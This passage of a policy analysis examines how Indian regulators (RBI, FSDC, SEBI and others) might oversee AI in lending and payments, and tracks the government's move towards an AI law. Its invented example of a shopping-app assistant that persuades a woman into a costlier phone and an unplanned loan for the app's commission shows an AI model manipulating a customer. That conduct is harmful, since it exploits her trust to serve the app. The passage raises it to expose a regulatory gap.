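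The RBI committee suggests that people periodically check a sample of AI decisions, for example 1 per cent, to catch a model that is getting worse without any visible fault. At that rate, a bank that refuses 10,000 applications a month would recheck 100 of them. Officers should decide these applications before seeing the model's decision, so that it cannot sway them.

Suppose the officers normally find five wrong refusals in 100, and the model then deteriorates until the true rate is ten. One month's sample might miss the change. Over three months they would find about 30 wrong refusals instead of the usual 15, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. The sample's reliability depends on the number of files, not the percentage. At a small bank with 300 refusals a month, 1 per cent is three files, which would reveal almost nothing. That bank would need to recheck about a third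 of its refusals to learn as much.

Banks can also test the reviewers. Airports project images of weapons onto scans of harmless bags to check whether security staff are paying attention. A bank could slip a few refusals it knows are wrong into an officer's queue and count how many she catches.

Rechecking matters more for refusals than for approvals, because a bank discovers its bad approvals when borrowers default but never learns which of the people it turned down would have repaid. A model can therefore look excellent in the bank's records while refusing thousands of good customers. One remedy is to lend to a small random sample of applicants who just missed the cut-off and see how many repay. The bank would lose money on some of these loans, but would learn whether its cut-off is in the right place.

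A 1 per cent sample would still miss the trader 99 times out of 100. She needs an appeal at which a person considers new evidence, and liability can give the bank a reason to run that appeal properly. If the bank has to pay whether its model, its vendor or its officer was at fault, it gains nothing by arguing over blame. It also has a motive to fix the cause, which the trader cannot do. SEBI's rule already works this way for investors, and the committee recommends the same for lending.

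Liability works well when the loss is easy to count, as when an AI agent sends ₹50,000 to the wrong account, but badly when a bank refuses a loan. A cloth trader, for example, would have to prove how much she would have sold at Diwali if she had received the loan. The RBI already has a rule that avoids a similar difficulty with credit records. A lender or credit bureau that takes more than 30 days to resolve a complaint must pay the customer ₹100 for each further day, and the customer does not have to prove any loss. A similar fixed payment for refusals that a bank cannot explain or reconsider in time would cost a careful bank little, but a bank that refuses thousands of people without checking their cases would pay a lot.

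## Coordination between regulators and the planned AI law

The RBI can inspect a bank that wrongly refuses a loan. But many loans now begin in shopping or taxi apps, and the companies that run these apps may not hold a financial licence. Sitharaman asked that no activity escape supervision because it falls between two sectors or runs on a technology platform, and her request applies directly to these loans.

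Malhotra had warned firms at the fest the day before not to build a business around "the gaps between regulatory categories", or to grow first and ask for forgiveness later. He said the RBI regulates by activity, so the same activity with the same risk gets the same treatment, whoever performs it. This approach works well for a loan, which is easy to recognise wherever a customer takes it out, but is harder to apply to an AI assistant that does several things in one conversation.

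### A shopping assistant that lends and pays

Suppose a woman asks the AI assistant in a shopping app for a phone costing about ₹15,000. The assistant recommends one at ₹24,000, offers her a 12-month loan of ₹20,000 from a partner lender, and pays the other ₹4,000 from her bank account by UPI, within a ₹5,000 limit she approved earlier. At 24 per cent a year, the loan costs her about ₹2,700 in interest, so she pays about ₹26,700 in all. The app earns a commission on both the phone and the loan.

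The example is invented but realistic. In October 2025, the NPCI, the payment company Razorpay and OpenAI announced a pilot that would let people shop and pay by UPI inside ChatGPT.

Each of the authorities in the table has power over part of the purchase:

| Authority | What it can do | What it cannot easily reach |
|---|---|---|
| RBI | Make the lender state the loan's full cost and answer for the app that found the customer; set the rules for UPI | The choice of phone, or a shopping company that holds no licence |
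| Competition Commission of India | Investigate and fine a dominant company that unfairly favours its own products or a partner | A smaller app, or a harm with no effect on competition |
| Data Protection Board | Fine a company that misuses personal data or fails to protect it | Bad advice based on data the customer agreed to share |
| CERT-In | Require a report of a cyber incident within six hours, and demand information | An assistant that works as its owner intended |

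The Data Protection Board cannot yet use its main powers over companies because the data protection law does not take full effect until 13 May 2027, according to Nadkarni's (2026) column on Indian digital policy, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

If the lender hides a fee or a hacker takes over the assistant, one of these four authorities has a suitable power. The gap appears if the phone works, the lender states its costs, the woman taps to accept the loan, and the payment stays within her limit. None of the authorities clearly covers a complaint that the assistant was talking her into a bigger purchase and a debt she had not planned, when she thought it was helping her.

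The RBI comes closest. Its digital lending rules require an app that works with several lenders to show the customer all the matching offers, and forbid it from using deceptive design to push one of them. The rules address steering a customer towards a particular loan, but do much less about steering her towards borrowing in the first place, which in this case began with the choice of phone.

A fifth body, the Central Consumer Protection Authority, may have a better claim, although press reports of Sitharaman's speech do not list consumer authorities among the bodies she wanted to coordinate. It can act against "dark patterns", designs that trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. In June 2026 it imposed what Nadkarni calls "very nominal" fines on the education company PhysicsWallah and the Indian arm of the software company McAfee for practices including basket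 sneaking, or adding something to a customer's order without asking.

An assistant that persuades through conversation is harder to police than misleading website design. An inspector can open a website and see a pre-ticked box, but the assistant may speak differently to every customer. It also may not need to deceive anyone. The chatbots in the political experiments persuaded people mainly with facts, and a sales assistant could do the same by listing true advantages of the more expensive phone. An inspector would need the company's logs and a way to compare thousands of conversations to find a pattern in how the assistant steers customers.

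There is also a gap in the rules on payment errors. If the assistant misinterprets the woman's request and orders two chargers for ₹2,000 each, it has made a payment she didn't want, but within a limit she approved. The RBI's rules on who bears a loss deal mainly with unauthorised payments, and it is unclear whether this would count as one. The app may refund her to keep her as a customer. If it refuses, her best route is probably a consumer court, which is a slow way to recover ₹4,000.

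The assistant's own legal status is also unsettled. The Information Technology Act of 2000 protects "intermediaries", such as social networks, from liability for much of what their users post. Manish Tewari, an opposition member of Parliament, asked whether chatbots qualify. The junior electronics minister, Jitin Prasada, said it depends on the service and on what the AI does in it, as Nadkarni reported in August. A shopping app that lists other people's products has a good claim to the protection, but a weaker one when its own assistant writes the recommendation.

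The authorities' responsibilities also overlap. If thieves steal loan applicants' data through the assistant, the lender has to tell both CERT-In and the RBI within hours, and from May 2027 it will also have to tell the Data Protection Board. Filling in three different forms may take time away from the people who should be stopping the attack. A common form would be a simple fix, but it would not help the woman with the expensive phone, because no authority has asked for a report about her.

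### What the FSDC can decide

In 2010, two Indian regulators fought publicly over who should oversee plans that combined life insurance with investment in shares. In April, SEBI barred 14 life insurers from selling the plans unless they registered with it, but the insurance regulator told them to carry on selling. The government ended the dispute in June with an emergency law that put the plans under the insurance regulator. The law also created a joint committee, chaired by the finance minister, to settle future disputes over products that fall under several financial regulators.

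That committee's decisions bind the RBI, SEBI and the insurance and pension regulators, so the finance minister has one forum that can assign a disputed product. But it cannot assign anything to the Competition Commission, the Data Protection Board or CERT-In, and its remit does not cover a shopping assistant, which is not the kind of financial product the law describes.

The FSDC has a much wider remit but much less power. The government set it up by a notification of 30 December 2010, according to Hello Banker's *32nd Meeting of the FSDC Sub-Committee*. Shankar IAS Parliament's *29th Meeting of Financial Stability and Development Council (FSDC)*, another guide for examination candidates, states that the council has no budget of its own. Its members are the heads of the financial regulators, senior finance ministry officials and the Chief Economic Adviser, and it can invite outside experts.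 Members can agree on a plan, ask for a study or follow up on earlier decisions, but nothing they agree is binding until each regulator uses its own legal powers.

A council of this kind can still get results when its members want the same thing. India's account aggregators grew out of FSDC discussions a decade ago. These licensed firms carry a customer's financial data from one institution to another with the customer's consent, but cannot read it. The data comes from firms under four regulators, so none of them could have built the system alone. The RBI wrote the licensing rules, and the others brought in the firms they supervise. No regulator had to give up authority, but settling a dispute over the shopping assistant might require one to do so.

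A sub-committee under the RBI governor does much of the detailed work. Its assessment of risks appears in the RBI's twice-yearly Financial Stability Report (Reserve Bank of India, *RBI releases the Financial Stability Report, June 2026*, 2026). Four other financial regulators, the electronics ministry's top civil servant and an official from the corporate affairs ministry were among those at its 14 May meeting, but the attendance list includes nobody from the Competition Commission or the Data Protection Board (Reserve Bank of India, *33rd Meeting of the FSDC Sub-Committee*, 2026). The two bodies' parent ministries can speak on policy, but their officials do not run the investigations and may not know what investigators are seeing.

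### The meeting of 23 October 2026

Six weeks after her speech, Sitharaman chaired the FSDC's 30th meeting in New Delhi. According to Business Standard's *FSDC flags AI boom, rising global bond yields as financial stability risks* (2026), the finance ministry said the council stressed the need for vigilance in view of "geopolitical uncertainties, AI boom and steep rise in global bond yields".

The phrase "AI boom" is ambiguous, but its mention alongside bond yields most likely signals a worry about investment and share prices. If investors lose faith in AI companies, the fall could hurt markets everywhere, including India's. That risk is serious, but it differs from the ones Sitharaman described in Mumbai. A bank that uses no AI could still lose money in an AI crash, and a lending model could produce unfair results for customers even while AI shares were booming. The published account does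 not mention the use of one model by many banks, AI agents that make payments, or a customer's right to appeal.

Regulators had a fuller answer on cybersecurity. The council took note of a Financial Sector Cyber Security Strategy written by a group of financial regulators and cybersecurity agencies with the finance and electronics ministries. In July, Free Press Journal's *India Plans National Cybersecurity Strategy For Finance Sector With AI Risk Focus* reported that the strategy would contain more than 50 recommendations. The group was working on common standards for reporting incidents, ways to manage risks from suppliers, and clearer responsibilities for regulators, financial firms and government agencies. If the final version keeps these features, it will meet Sitharaman's demand that each authority know its job, at least for cyberattacks.

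The strategy cannot be a response to her speech, because the FSDC had already considered one at its previous meeting, according to Hello Banker's *29th Meeting of Financial Stability and Development Council (FSDC)*. News On AIR's *FSDC Meeting* (2025) dates that meeting to 10 June 2025. The council took more than 16 months to move from considering a strategy to taking note of one, and in that time Anthropic announced Mythos and CERT-In began warning of attacks by AI. Prokerala's *FSDC reviews India's macro-financial stability amid rising global uncertainties* (2026) reports that the discussion also covered cybersecurity at regional rural banks, small lenders that would struggle most with many new duties. Neither report gives a date for carrying out the strategy.

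The members agreed that regulators should work together more closely to develop the financial sector, Business Standard reports. They had promised almost the same thing in June 2025, according to Indian PSU's *Union Minister Nirmala Sitharaman Chairs 29th Meeting*. They may have made progress in between, and the cyber strategy is a real piece of joint work. But the October decision does not specify a gap to address, a lead authority or a deadline, so it will be hard to tell whether the members have carried it out.

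Sitharaman's most practical step was to urge the council to meet more often, on a schedule fixed in advance. Although no council can respond as fast as attackers who use AI, it can decide beforehand who will respond. The attendance was also encouraging: Prokerala lists S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the electronics ministry, and Sanjay Bahl, the head of CERT-In, among those present. It mentions no one from the Competition Commission or the Data Protection Board.

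The meeting therefore addressed part of what she raised in her speech. It made progress on cyberattacks, where the authorities broadly agree on what counts as a failure, but did not settle who should supervise an AI product that nobody has attacked and that works as its owner intended.

### From existing laws to a promised new one

A dedicated AI law could settle that question, and the government has moved from opposing one to promising one.

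In October 2025, Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, told a conference that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law", according to NDTV's *India will have deepfake regulations very soon* (2025). He wanted technical tools, such as software for detecting deepfakes, alongside legal rules. Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI* quotes him as saying India, unlike Europe, consciously tilts towards innovation when it conflicts with regulation. Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation* reported that he made the same case at an event Sitharaman attended.

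The government's guidelines of 5 November 2025 followed this approach, setting out seven principles and no new legal duties. On 19 December, it told the upper house of Parliament that it could rely on existing laws and sector regulators, and did not need a single law at that stage. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) gives this history.

Vaishnaw's position began to shift in 2026. At the AI Impact Summit in February, he called for a new legal framework, but only for cybersecurity, according to Deccan Herald's *Govt mulling to create new legal framework to handle cyber security challenges* (2026). On 11 June, he said AI itself required a new law because the technology is so different from what existed when Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* reports that he also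 called it "a very complex topic".

On 3 July, Krishnan said existing law had been adequate for the first concerns about AI, such as deepfakes, because the ministry could write new rules under it. Now, he said, "We may need to make a new law." He gave no timetable (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 9 July, he said the ministry would start talking to interested groups and begin drafting.

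On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He said safety would be its most important subject and that it would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reports that he still thought law alone could not regulate AI, and that he said "the industry has to take the primary responsibility". His view of the industry's duty resembles Sitharaman's, but he had called for a law three months before she spoke, and the reports of his October statements do not mention her speech.

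On 23 October, the day the FSDC met, Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that demands legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The consultation paper was now due in "coming weeks". He named banking, finance and insurance among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but EconoTimes notes that he did not set out draft duties for them or explain why the government had changed its mind.

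The paper had not appeared by 6 December, about four weeks after the first deadline. Hindustan Times reported that day that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. Banks rely on encryption for almost everything they do, so a paper on AI safety that ignored it would look out of date. But new models now appear every few weeks, and waiting for a pause could delay the paper for years. The ministry can revise a consultation paper after collecting comments, so new developments are a weak reason to hold it back for long.

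No official text covers how the planned AI law would treat finance, so lenders do not know whether it would add to the RBI's model guidance, replace part of it or not apply to finance at all.

### One law or rules by sector

A single law could assign responsibility for the shopping assistant. For example, it could make a company responsible for what its assistant recommends and require it to tell customers when it earns a commission. These duties would apply whatever the assistant sold, and whether or not the company was a bank. A law could also place duties on the suppliers of AI models, which the RBI can regulate only indirectly, through the banks that buy from them.

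A general law would also treat people in similar situations alike. At present, an investor who gets bad advice from a broker's AI can rely on SEBI's firm rule that the broker is solely responsible, while a borrower turned down by a bank's AI has to rely largely on guidance. A job applicant rejected by an employer's AI may have less protection than either.

Without an AI law, courts have to fill the gaps one case at a time. Nadkarni reports that on 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, and asked why they had no effective process for victims who don't go to court. Unlike a minister, a stallholder probably can't afford a good lawyer to bring such a case.

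The best argument for sector rules is that regulators can issue them faster than Parliament can pass a law. In early June 2026 the RBI told banks and other firms to assess the gaps in their defences against frontier AI, get their boards' approval and send in the results by 30 June. The data protection law has taken much longer. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in August 2017, Parliament passed the law in August 2023, and it will take full effect almost ten years after the judgment. Even if a detailed AI law took half as long, the models it was written for would probably be out of use by the time it took effect.

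Sector regulators also understand the consequences of mistakes in their own fields. They know, for example, that delaying a suspicious payment by an hour is usually harmless, but delaying a trade that long can cause the investor heavy losses. A general AI authority would have to learn such differences. The RBI already has inspectors and can restrict a bank's business, whereas a new authority might spend its first years hiring while banks answered to two supervisors for the same model.

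A single AI law can be enforced by several regulators. The European Union's AI Act classes most AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but generally leaves financial supervisors to check that banks comply. India could do the same. The most useful Indian law would probably be a short one that sets a few general duties, lets each regulator write the details for its own sector, and names an authority for anything that no other regulator covers. That last provision matters most for the shopping assistant. The authority would need staff and the right to see a company's logs.

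India has some institutions to build on. According to Nadkarni, the government set up an AI Governance and Economic Group in April 2026 to coordinate ministries, with a committee of experts to support it. The AI Safety Institute develops tests and standards, but its work is mainly research. Neither role involves hearing customers' complaints. The group is also a second council alongside the FSDC, so the two will have to agree which of them handles AI in finance.

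### The fintech industry's own bodies

Industry bodies could fill some gaps sooner than a law. Malhotra announced on 10 September that the RBI had recognised the United FinTech Forum ("Unified" in some press reports) as a self-regulatory organisation. It is the second such organisation for fintech companies, after the Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment, which the RBI recognised at the 2024 fest. Malhotra expects these bodies to promote responsible conduct, set baseline standards, train members and represent them to regulators.

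Such a body can set standards for companies that the RBI does not license. Within a few months, the forum could, for instance, require members' assistants to state their commission before suggesting a loan. But membership is voluntary, and an expelled company can keep trading. A shopping platform may not consider itself a fintech firm. With two organisations, a company can also join the one with the easier code. The RBI could make membership matter more by telling lenders to work only with apps that belong to one of the two organisations.

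Sitharaman suggested a "federated" platform to represent Indian technology firms abroad. The term presumably means that existing associations would keep their independence but act together on some matters. According to The Hitavada, the platform could talk to foreign governments and regulators, find areas where countries' standards could be made compatible, and help companies with licences. It could also share practices on cybersecurity and data, and help firms earn money from their intellectual property in other countries.

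Laws on digital business are mostly national, so a small Indian payments company that wants to operate in five countries may need five licences and five sets of lawyers. Large companies can afford this, so the platform would help small firms most, provided large ones did not dominate it.

The reports differ on whom the platform would serve. Amar Ujala describes a platform for fintech, while The Hitavada describes one that would give the whole technology sector a voice. A fintech platform could grow out of the associations that organise the fest. A broader one would overlap with Nasscom, which has represented India's software industry since 1988 and already lobbies abroad.

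Sharing cybersecurity practices may be the platform's hardest task. A company that describes a weakness in its systems helps others fix theirs, but also reveals to its competitors, and perhaps its customers, that it was vulnerable. Companies usually share more when a neutral body removes their names first, which CERT-In could do better than a trade association.

By early December, neither the government nor an industry association appeared to have announced a plan for the platform.
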